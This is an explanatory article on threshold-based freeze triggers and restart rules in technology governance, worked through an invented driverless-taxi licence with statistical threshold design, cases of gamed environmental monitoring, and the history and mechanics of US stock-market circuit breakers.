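# Automatic freeze triggers in technology governance: how threshold-based pauses with public deliberation are designed, and what they have done

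## What an automatic freeze trigger is and what it is made of

An automatic freeze trigger is a rule, written in advance, that halts an activity when a measured quantity crosses a set limit. In its fullest form, the rule also states what must happen before the activity may resume, such as a public hearing followed by a vote. Stock exchanges and fisheries regulators use rules of this kind, and some AI companies have written versions for their own models. The terms vary by field. *Decision-Making Triggers, Adaptive Management, and Natural Resources Law and Planning* (Schultz and Nie, 2012), a study of how US agencies manage public land and wildlife, uses "triggers" to mean commitments, negotiated beforehand, about what an agency will do "if monitoring information shows x or y". A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, calls the AI version an if-then commitment. If a model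 has a certain dangerous capability, the developer delays the model until certain safeguards are in place.

### The seven parts

Suppose a city has licensed a company to run 200 driverless taxis and to add 50 more each month. Under a freeze trigger in the licence, the expansion stops if the city receives more than six reports of injuries involving the taxis in a calendar month. It restarts only after a public hearing and a city council vote.

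The indicator is the measured quantity, here the monthly number of injury reports. If the fleet doubles, reports will roughly double even if each taxi is as safe as before. A city worried about the danger of a single ride would therefore count injuries per kilometre driven, but one concerned with the load on its hospitals might keep the raw number. Near misses would give earlier warning than injuries, but they are harder to define, and most of the data on them comes from the company's own sensors.

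Who does the measuring is therefore part of the rule. The company has the best data and the most to lose by reporting them; police and hospital records are more independent but miss minor injuries. Nie and Schultz (2011), in *Decision Making Triggers in Adaptive Management*, recommend settling at the outset who designs, conducts, interprets and pays for the monitoring. Otherwise, monitoring often does not happen. Schultz and Nie cite a review of habitat conservation plans, under which US landowners agree to protect species, that found barely half had a clear monitoring programme. Courts provide limited help. In 2004 the US Supreme Court declined to enforce a federal agency's promise to monitor off-road vehicles and close land to them if warranted, because a general promise in a land-use plan did not bind the agency. Judges are more willing to intervene when an agency must monitor before it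 can do something it wants to do. The taxi licence can use the same approach by barring the company from adding taxis in June if it has no verified count for May.

The threshold is the value at which the freeze begins, in this case the seventh injury report. Schultz and Nie consider where to set it the hardest question about triggers, because the answer depends on how cautious people want to be. A low threshold causes false alarms, in which the freeze begins although the risk has not risen, while a high one delays the freeze until after avoidable harm. They add that the population minimums in wildlife law tend to trigger action too late, and they describe a graded alternative modelled on traffic lights, under which four injury reports might slow the taxi rollout and seven stop it. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which put 98 statements to 166 experts, participants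 generally agreed that several kinds of stakeholder should set thresholds together.

The rule must also specify which activity it halts. The city could stop the monthly additions, clear every driverless taxi from the streets, or suspend one version of the software. The invented licence stops only the additions, so 200 taxis keep running and the danger that set off the freeze continues at its present level. Land agencies often choose an even milder response. At the Pinedale Anticline gas field in Wyoming, a 15 per cent fall in the mule deer population requires the Bureau of Land Management to choose from a prepared list of responses, such as buying out leases or improving habitat, which do not necessarily freeze any activity.

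The fifth part is who or what starts the halt. If the licence suspends the expansion as soon as the city publishes a count above six, the halt starts automatically. If the transport commissioner must first sign an order, the commissioner can wait for another month's figures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one AI developer's policy because it required a review before deployment but did not clearly commit the developer to putting development on hold. The paper calls for wording that leaves "as little discretion as is reasonably possible" when the decision is made.

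A halt may last for a fixed period, be open-ended, or combine the two. The city might set a minimum of 30 days, to give investigators time, and require the council to hold its hearing within 90 days, so that opponents of the taxis cannot prolong the halt indefinitely by never scheduling the hearing.

The restart rule is the condition for resuming. When that condition is public discussion of evidence and reasons, it is a deliberation requirement. If the rule calls for a hearing and a vote, the drafters also have to decide what the company must show about the cause of the crashes, whether the council may allow a smaller expansion than before, and what happens if the vote is tied. Legislators can easily neglect these details. The legal scholar Oren Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in *The Law of Stop* (2026) and found that none gave a complete account of when operation may resume.

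### Neighbouring kinds of halt

Several other devices stop an activity, and people often use their names interchangeably. The devices differ in what starts the halt and what happens if nobody acts afterwards.

| Kind of halt | What starts it | If nobody acts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze trigger with a restart rule | An indicator crosses its threshold | The activity stays halted |
| Circuit breaker | An indicator crosses its threshold | The activity resumes after a short, fixed time |
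| Sunset clause | A set date arrives | The law or power ends |
| Moratorium | A legislature, government or other body decides | The halt ends on its date, or continues until its condition holds |
| Precautionary pause | People judge early evidence to be worrying, without a numerical threshold | The halt usually continues until those who ordered it lift it |
| Discretionary emergency power | An official invokes a legal power | The order usually stands until it expires, or until the official or a court ends it |

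The default in the right-hand column determines who has to make the case. Under the taxi licence, the new cars stay in the depot if the council does nothing, so the company must persuade the council. If the city had written a 48-hour circuit breaker instead, the cars would go on the road after 48 hours unless someone acted, and whoever wanted them kept off would have to make the case. A sunset clause can work either way, because driverless taxis stop if it ends their permission to operate and return if it ends a ban.

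The left-hand column separates rules from judgements. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two models made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, then restored access in stages, finishing on July 1. Perez recounts that the government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. The ban was a judgement because no preset number triggered it. The US aviation regulator's emergency order of March 2019 against flying the Boeing 737-8 and 737-9 was also a judgement by officials.

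A precautionary pause also rests on judgement, usually with less evidence. Vermeule writes in *Precautionary Constitutionalism* that precautionary principles place the burden of uncertainty on those who propose a potentially unsafe technology, and critics answer that the status quo has risks too. For example, human taxi drivers also injure people. A freeze trigger divides the burden differently. The company may expand without proving anything further until the seventh report, and from then on it must make its case.

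### Binding oneself in advance

Discretion may not be enough to stop dangerous activities, because officials do not always act on the dangers they see. *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 72 cases of US banks that had difficulty meeting minimum capital standards. (Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses first.) The regulators had wide discretion and all preferred to work informally with the banks. GAO judged that they should have used stronger measures in 37 of the cases. GAO had the benefit of hindsight, but the other cases give its judgment some support, because banks typically improved when regulators took their most aggressive actions.

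Congress responded in 1991 with a set of mandatory triggers called prompt corrective action. Regulators must sort banks into five categories by capital and take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls. The triggers did poorly in their first serious test, the financial crisis that began in 2007. According to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), every bank that entered the process for lack of capital and then failed cost the deposit insurance fund money, and these losses were about as large, relative to the banks' assets, as those from failed banks that had never entered it. The comparison covers only failures, so it leaves out any bank that the triggers pushed into raising capital in time. The main fault is that bad loans and bad management show up before capital drops, so a bank may be past saving by the time the trigger fires. GAO had already described capital as a lagging indicator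 in 1991.

The regulators were free to act before the mandatory trigger, but they did not do so consistently. More than 80 per cent of the failed banks had been on a watch list, for over a year on average. In many cases the regulators took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days before the bank failed or hit the mandatory trigger. GAO therefore recommended that regulators consider additional, earlier triggers. It returned to the subject in *Bank Supervision* (2024), after Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. The trade publication Banking Dive quotes GAO as saying that the lack of an enforceable Federal Reserve rule on governance and risk management "may have contributed to delays". On this record, choosing a bad indicator and leaving the decision to officials are both real dangers.

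Committing in advance has benefits besides guarding against hesitation. Schultz and Nie report the legal scholar Holly Doremus's argument that such commitments allow decisions to be made before a controversy intensifies and give regulated firms some certainty. The Carnegie primer notes that people who disagree about whether an AI danger is close can still agree on what to do if it arrives.

Setting a trigger in advance can also make it more impartial. Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, analyses rules that leave decision-makers uncertain about who will gain or lose, so that even a self-interested official has reason to choose what is best overall. He writes about the US Constitution, but the idea also applies to freeze triggers. A city that fixes the injury limit before inviting bids cannot tailor it to a favoured company. Once a single company holds the licence,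 this protection is weak, because every councillor knows whom the limit will bind. Vermeule also notes that decision-makers under such rules have less information and less motive to act at all.

Nobody can write a rule for everything, as Martin Nie conceded when he proposed triggers for US forest planning in *Trigger Itch* (2010). In the taxi city, a drunk driver could hit a parked driverless taxi and injure seven people, and the expansion would freeze even though the software had done nothing wrong. It would be worse if a fault made the taxis block ambulances, because people could die without a single report of the kind that the rule counts. Officials could miss such a danger if they come to treat any month under the limit as safe and stop using their own judgement. Bank regulators in the 1980s did something similar when they tended to concentrate their enforcement on capital, even before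 the law required any trigger. A sensible city would keep its ordinary power to order a halt, so that the threshold sets the latest point for action but officials can still act earlier.

### What public deliberation adds

The case for public deliberation before a restart is that resuming is partly a question of value, about how many injuries a cheaper ride is worth and who should bear them. A restart rule could instead leave the public out and let the expansion continue once an engineer certifies the repaired software. The US National Academies describe deliberation as a process in which people come to understand an issue through one another's knowledge and judgement, without assuming consensus. They consider it part of what democracy means and say it also makes decisions more rational and more legitimate.

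In the taxi city, a school crossing guard might tell the hearing that the taxis creep through the same crossing every morning, which no injury report records. The hearing also puts the restart under scrutiny. The company wants to resume and the council that invited it may want the same, but both have to produce their evidence in an open session. Chwalisz, in *Reimagining democratic institutions*, a chapter in a study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), adds that deliberation by a representative group of citizens gives politicians legitimacy for hard choices and limits the influence of money. These benefits are mostly expectations, and Chwalisz notes that permanent citizens' bodies were too new for there to be much evidence of their impact.

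Forms of public deliberation differ in who takes part and how long they take. Beierle (1998), in *Public Participation in Environmental Decisions*, classes public hearings and advisory committees as traditional forms and citizen juries as a newer one. A public hearing is quick and open to anyone, so most of those who attend are the people with the most at stake or the most time. A citizens' panel corrects for this by drawing its members by lot and giving them evidence to study, but it is slower. In Oregon, panels that review ballot measures have averaged 22 people and 4.4 days. In German-speaking Belgium, panels of 25 to 50 people meet at least three times over three months, so a freeze that waited for one would last at least three months.

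An open expert committee, which publishes its evidence and reasoning, is well suited to judging whether the software fault is gone, but it has no mandate to decide how much risk the city should accept. A legislature has that mandate, but its vote is subject to the political pressures that made an advance rule attractive. A referendum lets every voter take part, though most have little time to study the details. Oregon's panels try to address this by drafting a statement of the main facts and arguments, which goes to every voter in the official pamphlet.

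One model in the OECD's *Eight ways to institutionalise deliberative democracy* is a law that requires deliberation before certain decisions. France has, since 2011, required public debates before any change to its bioethics laws. Mongolia began requiring deliberative polls, in which a sample of citizens discusses an issue, before constitutional amendments and urban planning projects in 2017. In both countries a proposal triggers the requirement, rather than a measured indicator. Chwalisz suggests extending such requirements to new laws on emerging technology. These requirements remain rare. Only 14 of the 289 deliberative processes in the OECD's database were institutionalised.

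Citizens' panels can also be fragile. In 2019 Madrid gave 49 citizens, chosen by lot, the power to send proposals to a local referendum. The city's government changed within months, and by February 2020 politicians and civil servants had taken back control of the panel. If a frozen activity had needed the citizens' approval to restart, it could not have restarted.

### Perez's four questions

Perez asks what can technically be stopped (technical affordances), who may stop it (interruption authority), on what evidence (epistemic triggers), and whose knowledge counts (epistemic standing). These questions divide the subject differently from the seven parts and are useful for finding gaps in them.

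A rule can halt only what can technically be stopped. Holding back 50 new taxis is easy, but stopping 200 moving ones at once could strand passengers in tunnels and cause the injuries that the rule exists to prevent. A wider freeze would therefore need an orderly sequence, like the shutdown of a chemical plant. It also matters who may stop a system, as Perez's account of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, illustrates. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom and his clothing caught in the steps. For more than twenty minutes riders passed the marked stop button, which any of them could have pressed, and he died ten days later. Everyone present had the authority to stop the escalator and no one used it, which is a reason to let a measured signal start the halt where one is available.

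The indicator and threshold together settle the question about evidence. The question of whose knowledge counts comes up twice, when someone produces the tally and when the council hears the case for restarting. If only the company's engineers can read the driving logs, residents at the hearing can do little more than decide whether to believe the engineers. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence that a stop must be based on. The taxi licence would need a similar clause that also covers the evidence for restarting.

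## Setting the threshold: false alarms, late alarms and gaming

The invented taxi licence stops the expansion at the seventh injury report in a month, but nothing so far justifies that number. To choose a sensible threshold, the city has to know how much the monthly count varies when nothing is wrong. Suppose the taxis produce an average of two reports a month and the incidents are independent. The monthly count then follows the Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events. The chance of exactly k reports is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!, where λ is the average. With λ at 2, six or more reports occur by chance in 1.7 per cent of months. If a software fault doubles the average to four, six or more reports occur in 21 per cent of months, so a freeze set at six reports would take 4.7 months on average to trigger.

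| Freeze begins at | False alarm in a given month | At least one false alarm in a year | Average wait after the true rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 reports | 14% | 84% | 1.8 months |
| 5 reports | 5.3% | 48% | 2.7 months |
| 6 reports | 1.7% | 18% | 4.7 months |
| 7 reports | 0.5% | 5% | 9.0 months |

Lowering the threshold from six to five shortens the period of danger by two months, but raises the chance of a needless freeze within the year from 18 to 48 per cent. Any threshold involves this trade-off when the city counts events this rare, but counting something more common, such as near misses, reduces it. If there are normally 20 near misses a month, a threshold of 30 gives a false alarm in about 2 per cent of months and detects a doubling of that rate in the first month about 96 per cent of the time.

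The table also assumes that the normal rate stays at two. If the fleet grew by 50 taxis a month, it would double in four months, and the normal rate would double with it. The last column would then give the average time to a false alarm.

### Why repeated checks need a correction

The city runs a 1.7 per cent risk every month, which compounds to 18 per cent over a year (1 − 0.9834^12) and 87 per cent over ten years. Regulators who monitor new vaccines face the same problem more acutely, because they check the accumulating data every week.

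Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945, reprinted 1992) gives a solution. The analyst divides the probability of the data so far if the danger is real by their probability if all is normal, and updates this ratio as data arrive. For the taxis, with a doubled rate as the danger, the ratio after n months and c reports is 2^c × e^(−2n). Each report doubles it, and each month divides it by about 7.4. The city freezes the expansion when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and declares the taxis normal when it falls to β/(1 − α), where α is the false-alarm risk the city will tolerate and β is the risk of missing a real doubling.

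With α at 5 per cent and β at 10 per cent, the upper limit is 18. If the city checked at the end of each month, it would freeze on a total of eight reports after one month, ten after two or sixteen after four. The true risk of a false alarm is at most α/(1 − β), or 5.6 per cent, and the true risk of a miss is at most β/(1 − α), or 10.5 per cent, however many checks the test takes. A city that wants only an alarm, with no all-clear, can drop the lower limit and freeze when the ratio reaches 1/α, or 20. While the taxis are safe, the expected value of the ratio is 1 at every check, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent.

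Wald's test also needs less data. Wang (2026) shows that it cuts the average sample by 36 to 75 per cent, compared with a fixed-size test with equal error risks, in the related problem of detecting a drift in a randomly moving quantity. Its weakness is that the analyst must choose in advance how large an increase to detect. If the city sets the test to detect a doubling from two reports a month to four, but the rate rises only to three, the likelihood ratio barely drifts upward.

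Vaccine monitors therefore use a "maximised" version, which compares the normal rate with whatever higher rate fits the data best. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) gives the score for Poisson counts as (μ − c) + c × ln(c/μ), where c is the number of events so far and μ the number expected. After three months the taxi city expects 6 reports. Thirteen reports would score 3.05 and fourteen 3.86. If the watch lasts until the city would expect 25 reports, a little over a year, the limit that holds the total false-alarm risk to 5 per cent is 3.68, so the fourteenth report starts the freeze. A city that looked only once, after three months, could act on eleven reports at the same risk, three fewer, because it would have only one chance to raise a false alarm.

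Kulldorff and Silva calculate such limits exactly. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022) describes a simulation that gives the same kind of limit and is easier to picture. The analyst simulates a million histories in which the product is harmless, records the highest score each one reaches, and picks the lowest limit that no more than 5 per cent of those scores exceed.

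The maximised test detects a doubled rate much more often than a simple monthly count. In a ten-month watch, the rule of seven reports a month has a 4 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 69 per cent chance of detecting a doubled rate. The maximised test, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, detects it 92 per cent of the time, after three and a half months on average. Kulldorff and Silva improve the test further by requiring at least three to six events before an alarm, because if one early event can trigger an alarm, the limit has to be stricter for all later events.

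These figures assume that the rate doubled on the first day. If a software update introduces the fault in month eight, the seven normal months before it weaken the evidence of a higher rate, so the city would do better to restart the test with each new version. The test is also harder to explain than a count. Anyone at a public hearing can check whether a count has reached seven, but few could check a logarithmic score, which is a drawback for a rule that depends on public trust. As a compromise, statisticians could work out the limits in advance so that the licence can list them in a plain table of months and reports.

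### Weighing the two errors

Statistics can describe the trade-off between false alarms and late alarms, but somebody still has to decide how many needless freezes to accept for one month of earlier warning. The expected yearly loss from a threshold is roughly F × a + q × H × d, where F is the loss from a needless freeze, a the expected number of false alarms a year, q the yearly chance that the danger rises, H the harm done in each month of delay before the freeze, and d the average delay in months.

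Suppose a needless freeze costs $1 million and the chance of a real doubling is one in ten each year. If each month of delay does $500,000 of harm, a threshold of six costs about $430,000 a year, compared with $510,000 for seven and $770,000 for five. Six remains best until a month of delay costs about $2.2 million. Five is best from there up to about $12 million, and four is best above that.

Irreversible harm raises H, because no later repair or compensation can make up for it, so the best threshold is lower. But at a threshold of four reports, the rule would freeze a perfectly safe rollout in most years, and at that point the city needs a better indicator more than a lower threshold.

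Sometimes the response is hard to reverse too. *Choosing optimal trigger points for ex situ, in toto conservation* deals with the decision to take every surviving animal of a threatened species into captivity. Waiting risks further decline, but it gives protection in the wild more time to work and lets managers learn how fast the population is falling. Most freezes are easier to undo, which favours a lower threshold, although a small company might not survive a long freeze.

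People who agree on this logic can still choose very different thresholds. Nie and Schultz describe a dispute over wolves in Montana and Idaho, where the states based their triggers on a federal recovery standard of 30 breeding pairs and 300 wolves, while the groups challenging them argued for 2,000 to 5,000 wolves. The two sides disagreed about how much risk of losing the wolves was tolerable, so better monitoring would not have closed the gap.

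Discussion seems to change the triggers people set. *The value of capturing diverse perspectives during threatened species decision-making* (Hilton, 2023) reports on teams of three or four conservation practitioners in New Zealand and New South Wales who set triggers for a hypothetical decline in a species they managed. Team members almost always began with different trigger points, and after discussion they tended to add more triggers and to act sooner. All of them worked in conservation, however, and a group that included people who stood to lose from the action might have moved the other way.

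### Warning levels, restart levels and forecasts

A city can ease the trade-off between false alarms and late alarms by adding a warning level that is reached before the threshold. US agencies adopted two levels for salmon in the Columbia River. The early warning is triggered when the four-year average number of adult fish falls to a level that had less than a 20 per cent chance of occurring, and the "significant decline" trigger is set at 10 per cent. The agencies meant the warning to give them one or two years' notice.

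A warning level produces many more false alarms. If the taxi rule gave a warning at four reports, 14 per cent of normal months would trigger one. The response therefore has to be limited, such as weekly counts or an inspection of the vehicles involved. Officials may also stop paying attention to the warnings. Limited responses can also replace more substantial ones. Oregon objected that the salmon triggers would trip long after the fish had declined to dangerous levels, and would then lead to plans and studies instead of help for the fish. In 2011 a federal judge rejected the wider plan because it relied on future actions that were not "reasonably certain to occur".

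A freeze can start and stop repeatedly if the same threshold triggers and lifts it. Suppose the true rate has settled at six reports a month and the freeze lifts as soon as a month has fewer than seven. The expansion would then stop or start about every second month, though nothing about the taxis had changed. Engineers avoid this in thermostats by switching the heating off at a higher temperature than the one that switches it on. The city could similarly require two successive months of three reports or fewer before it schedules the hearing. A company still at six reports a month would wait about 50 months on average to pass, while one that had brought the rate back to two would wait about two and a half. The stricter rule would add a month or two of delay for a company that has already fixed the fault.

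A restart level works only if the indicator still measures the problem during the freeze. Under the licence, the existing 200 taxis keep running, so reports keep coming. If the city cleared every taxi from the streets, the count would drop to zero at once, whether or not the software had improved.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Germany wrote separate conditions for starting and ending restrictions into law. Its federal "emergency brake", in force from 23 April to 30 June 2021, applied district by district. Under the health ministry's draft, if new infections over seven days exceeded 100 per 100,000 residents on three successive days, restrictions would begin two days later. They included a curfew from 10 pm to 5 am and limits on shops, restaurants and private meetings. They ended two days after the figure had stayed below 100 for five successive working days.

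The threshold was the same for imposing and lifting restrictions, and only the number of consecutive days required differed. This prevented a single day below 100 from lifting the rules, but a district hovering around 100 could still go in and out of restrictions every few weeks. An ordinance in the state of Saxony-Anhalt, the *Dreizehnte Verordnung über Maßnahmen zur Eindämmung der Ausbreitung des neuartigen Coronavirus*, also set a lower threshold, allowing further reopening only after five days below 50.

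The brake was automatic. The parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2021), explains that the restrictions applied directly by law, without any order from the states. Federal legislators chose this design because the states had agreed on a brake themselves but had not applied it consistently. The law did not require public deliberation, so a district's restrictions ended once its count had stayed low for long enough.

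According to the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, the city-state's parliament, the brake's purpose was to keep the health system working. Infections come before hospital admissions, so the infection count served as a rough forecast of the harm legislators cared about. By September 2021 the law gave priority to the situation in hospitals, which was a more direct measure of the harm but left less time to act.

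Forecasts matter most when harm lags behind its cause, as with earthquakes that continue after a company stops injecting fluid underground. Conservationists raised the same worry about grizzly bears, whose numbers may not fall until years after habitat is lost. *Managing the effects of multiple stressors on wildlife populations in their ecosystems* recommends watching birth and survival rates or the animals' health, which change before the population does.

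In the timber company Plum Creek's conservation plan for 1.6 million acres in the north-western United States, one trigger is a statistically significant rise of 1.0°C in stream temperature. The company therefore has to respond to warm water without waiting for fish numbers to fall. The plan sets the significance level at 0.1, which accepts a one-in-ten chance of a false alarm in each test. A forecast or stand-in measure can also fail to match the actual harm, since streams may warm without hurting the fish, or the fish may die of something else. The parties can also argue about the model used, and whoever runs it gains some of the discretion that the trigger was supposed to remove.

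### Gaming the indicator

All these calculations assume that the count is accurate. If the taxi company hides one report in four, a rate that has doubled to four a month appears as three, and the average wait for a freeze at a threshold of six grows from 4.7 months to twelve. The temptation to hide reports is strongest when the count is just below the threshold, because hiding a single report can then prevent a freeze.

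Chinese air quality figures show this pattern. The government defined a "blue sky day" as one with a pollution index of 100 or less, and from 2003 a city needed blue sky days at least 80 per cent of the time to qualify for a national award. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* found a suspicious break at exactly 100 in the official figures of 37 large cities, and the break grew after 2003. Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, judged that about half the cities they examined had reported dubious values around the cut-off. Reported levels of coarse particles rose by 35 per cent as soon as the central government automated the monitors, and remained at that level, according to Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) in *Can technology solve the principal-agent problem?*.

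A party can also change what the readings mean without altering the readings themselves. At the Pinedale gas field, the Bureau of Land Management measured declines in mule deer against their number in 2006, six years after drilling intensified. Critics accused it of building the earlier losses into the baseline. They also objected that it had combined the local herd with a larger one, which would dilute any local decline. A taxi company could similarly record a passenger's bruises as a "comfort event" rather than an injury.

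A third method is to measure only when the results will be good. Some US sites sample the air every sixth day, and *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to show that the air is significantly worse on the days in between. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) found that one monitor in Jersey City took a third fewer samples on days with a pollution alert, and identified 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors that showed a similar pattern. Missing data should therefore count against whoever was supposed to supply them.

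Some responses to a threshold involve no dishonesty. Polluters in Zou's study cut emissions on monitored days, and traders who rush to sell before a market halt can trigger the halt, which economists call the magnet effect.

Independent measurement helps if the measurers are actually independent. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that 29 per cent of these audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. They ran an experiment with 473 plants and the state regulator. For half of the plants, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat a fifth of the readings unannounced. In the second year it also linked pay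 to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80 per cent, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the changes were made together, the experiment cannot separate their effects, so a city that copied only the cheapest one might see a much smaller improvement.

China's later experience suggests that a party that loses control of its monitors will look for another way to influence the readings. In 2016 the central government took air monitoring stations away from cities, which had been known to spray water near the sensors, and handed them to six private firms that it selected and paid. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) shows that cities then began giving other contracts to the firm that ran their stations. The chance that a city had such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 per cent. After the contracts, pollution readings at the stations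 fell while satellite measurements did not, and officials took less action against polluting firms nearby. By the paper's rough estimate, the contracts cancelled at least 65 per cent of the improvement from the reform in the cities that awarded them.

The taxi licence could guard against this by barring whoever verifies the injury count from doing any other business with the company or the city's transport department. It could also require a regular comparison of the count with hospital admissions, which would serve the same purpose as the satellite. The two counts would never match exactly, but a widening gap would be a reason to investigate, even in a month with only three reports.

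## Trading halts on the US and Chinese stock markets

Like a freeze trigger, the circuit breaker on US stock exchanges has an indicator (a stock index), thresholds fixed in advance and an automatic halt. It does not require deliberation, and trading resumes after a set time. Exchanges record trades to a fraction of a second, so researchers can study in unusual detail how people behave as a threshold approaches and after a halt ends.

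### From the 1987 crash to percentage thresholds

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by 508 points, or 22.6 per cent. Its largest one-day fall in the 1929 crash was 12.8 per cent. President Reagan asked a task force led by the investment banker Nicholas Brady to find out why, and it delivered its report, known as the Brady report, the following January (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988). The report put much of the blame on portfolio insurance, a strategy in which a fund sells mechanically as prices fall in order to limit its losses. Three such funds sold nearly $2 billion of shares that day, and other investors sold because they expected more of this selling.

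The exchanges could not keep up, and by midday on 20 October they were suspending individual shares, options and futures (contracts tied to the later value of an index) without coordination, amid rumours that the firms that settle trades might fail. The Brady report recommended planned halts as an alternative to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". It recommended that they cover shares, options and futures together, since these were in effect one market and sellers shut out of one part could move to another.

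A halt may also interrupt panic. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares some crashes to bank runs, with people selling mainly because they expect others to sell.

The idea had sceptics. The head of the New York Stock Exchange did not endorse it, according to *Exchange Head Backs Panel’s Crash Analysis* in the Los Angeles Times. Gould (1988), the Treasury official who chaired the federal working group on the subject, warned Congress that narrow limits and frequent shutdowns would be self-defeating. *‘Circuit Breaker’ Proposed to Limit Markets’ Volatility*, in the same newspaper, quoted Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve chairman, as hoping never to see a halt.

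The exchanges adopted their first thresholds in October 1988. A fall of 250 points in the Dow, then about 12 per cent, would stop trading for an hour, and a fall of 400 points would stop it for two. The working group had expected officials to review the thresholds every quarter. But the thresholds did not keep pace with the market, and by July 1996 a 250-point fall was only 4.5 per cent of the Dow. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but the Dow kept rising.

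The rule first halted trading on 27 October 1997, when the Dow reached the 350-point threshold at 2:36 pm. Trading resumed at 3:06 pm, and the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, triggering a second halt. That halt was supposed to last an hour, but less than an hour of trading remained, so the market closed for the day. The Dow rose 4.7 per cent the next day.

Neither halt was necessary, according to a staff report for the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), which was made up of the heads of the main financial regulators. The Dow had fallen by 4.5 per cent when the first halt began, as it had on 11 earlier days since 1945. Brokers were not short of cash, and most traders spent the 30 minutes waiting. On this account, the first halt was a false alarm that occurred because the threshold was set in points rather than as a percentage.

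The threshold for a related rule had shrunk even more relative to the index. The New York Stock Exchange restricted certain computerised trades whenever the Dow moved by 50 points, which was about 2.5 per cent in 1988 but less than 0.7 per cent ten years later. By then the restriction was taking effect more than once per trading day on average.

In April 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages. They have changed the numbers once since then, in 2012.

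| Adopted | First threshold | Second threshold | Third threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points (12%): 1 hour | 400 points (19%): 2 hours | None |
| 1997 | 350 points (5.4%): 30 minutes | 550 points (8.5%): 1 hour | None |
| 1998 | 10%: 1 hour | 20%: 2 hours | 30%: rest of the day |
| 2012 | 7%: 15 minutes | 13%: 15 minutes | 20%: rest of the day |

(The lengths are for halts early in the day, and the bracketed percentages are those at the time of adoption.)

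The flash crash of 6 May 2010 prompted the 2012 change. The Dow dropped by about 9 per cent that afternoon and rebounded within minutes. Trading continued because the first threshold was 10 per cent, and it did not apply after 2:30 pm in any case. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the US exchanges and the brokerage industry's own regulator, says that the industry in effect compromised between levels that had proved too low in 1997 and too high in 2010.

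### How the US rule works today

Each morning a central data system calculates the values 7, 13 and 20 per cent below the previous close of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies. On 4 November 2026 the index closed at 7,688.62, so the next day's thresholds were 7,150.42, 6,689.10 and 6,150.90. The system checks the index every second from 9:30 am.

If the index falls to the first value before 3:25 pm, every US exchange stops trading shares and share options for 15 minutes. Each share then reopens through an auction, which collects buy and sell orders and matches them at a single price. A fall to the second value triggers another 15-minute halt. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, so if the market recovers after the first halt and then falls past 7 per cent again, trading continues unless the fall reaches 13 per cent.

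The first two thresholds stop applying at 3:25 pm, which lets the market reach its normal close at 4 pm. Funds need closing prices to value their holdings, and some traders could lose heavily if they cannot complete their trades that day. A 20 per cent fall at any time closes the market for the rest of the day.

Individual shares can collapse without the index showing it. During the flash crash, most shares stayed within 10 per cent of their price just before it, but a few traded at one cent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, responded with pauses for single shares and later replaced them with price bands under a plan called Limit Up-Limit Down. The band normally extends 5 per cent either side of a share's average price over the past five minutes for large companies, and 10 per cent for most smaller ones. Exchanges may not carry out trades outside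 the band, and if a share stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes.

The band moves with the price, so it blocks a sudden plunge but allows a share to fall a long way in small steps. The market-wide rule measures the fall from the previous day's close, so a slow decline can trigger it too.

### The four halts of March 2020

The current thresholds halted the market four times in eight trading days as Covid-19 spread.

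| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 am | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On 16 March the index crossed the threshold one second after the opening, before most of its shares had completed their opening auctions. Futures trade overnight, but they gave only partial warning of the early halts because their own rule stopped them from falling by more than 5 per cent, so nobody could tell from them how much further shares would drop. The futures exchange has since widened this limit to 7 per cent, and after a halt it now reopens five minutes before the stock market to give share traders a price to go by.

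The halts worked mechanically. Exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities on time, and every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The MWCB Working Group also looked for signs that buyers and sellers had withdrawn. The opening and reopening auctions together handled about as many shares as a normal opening in January. Quoted prices fluctuated more than on other turbulent days that spring, but soon after each reopening the fluctuations fell to the level of those days.

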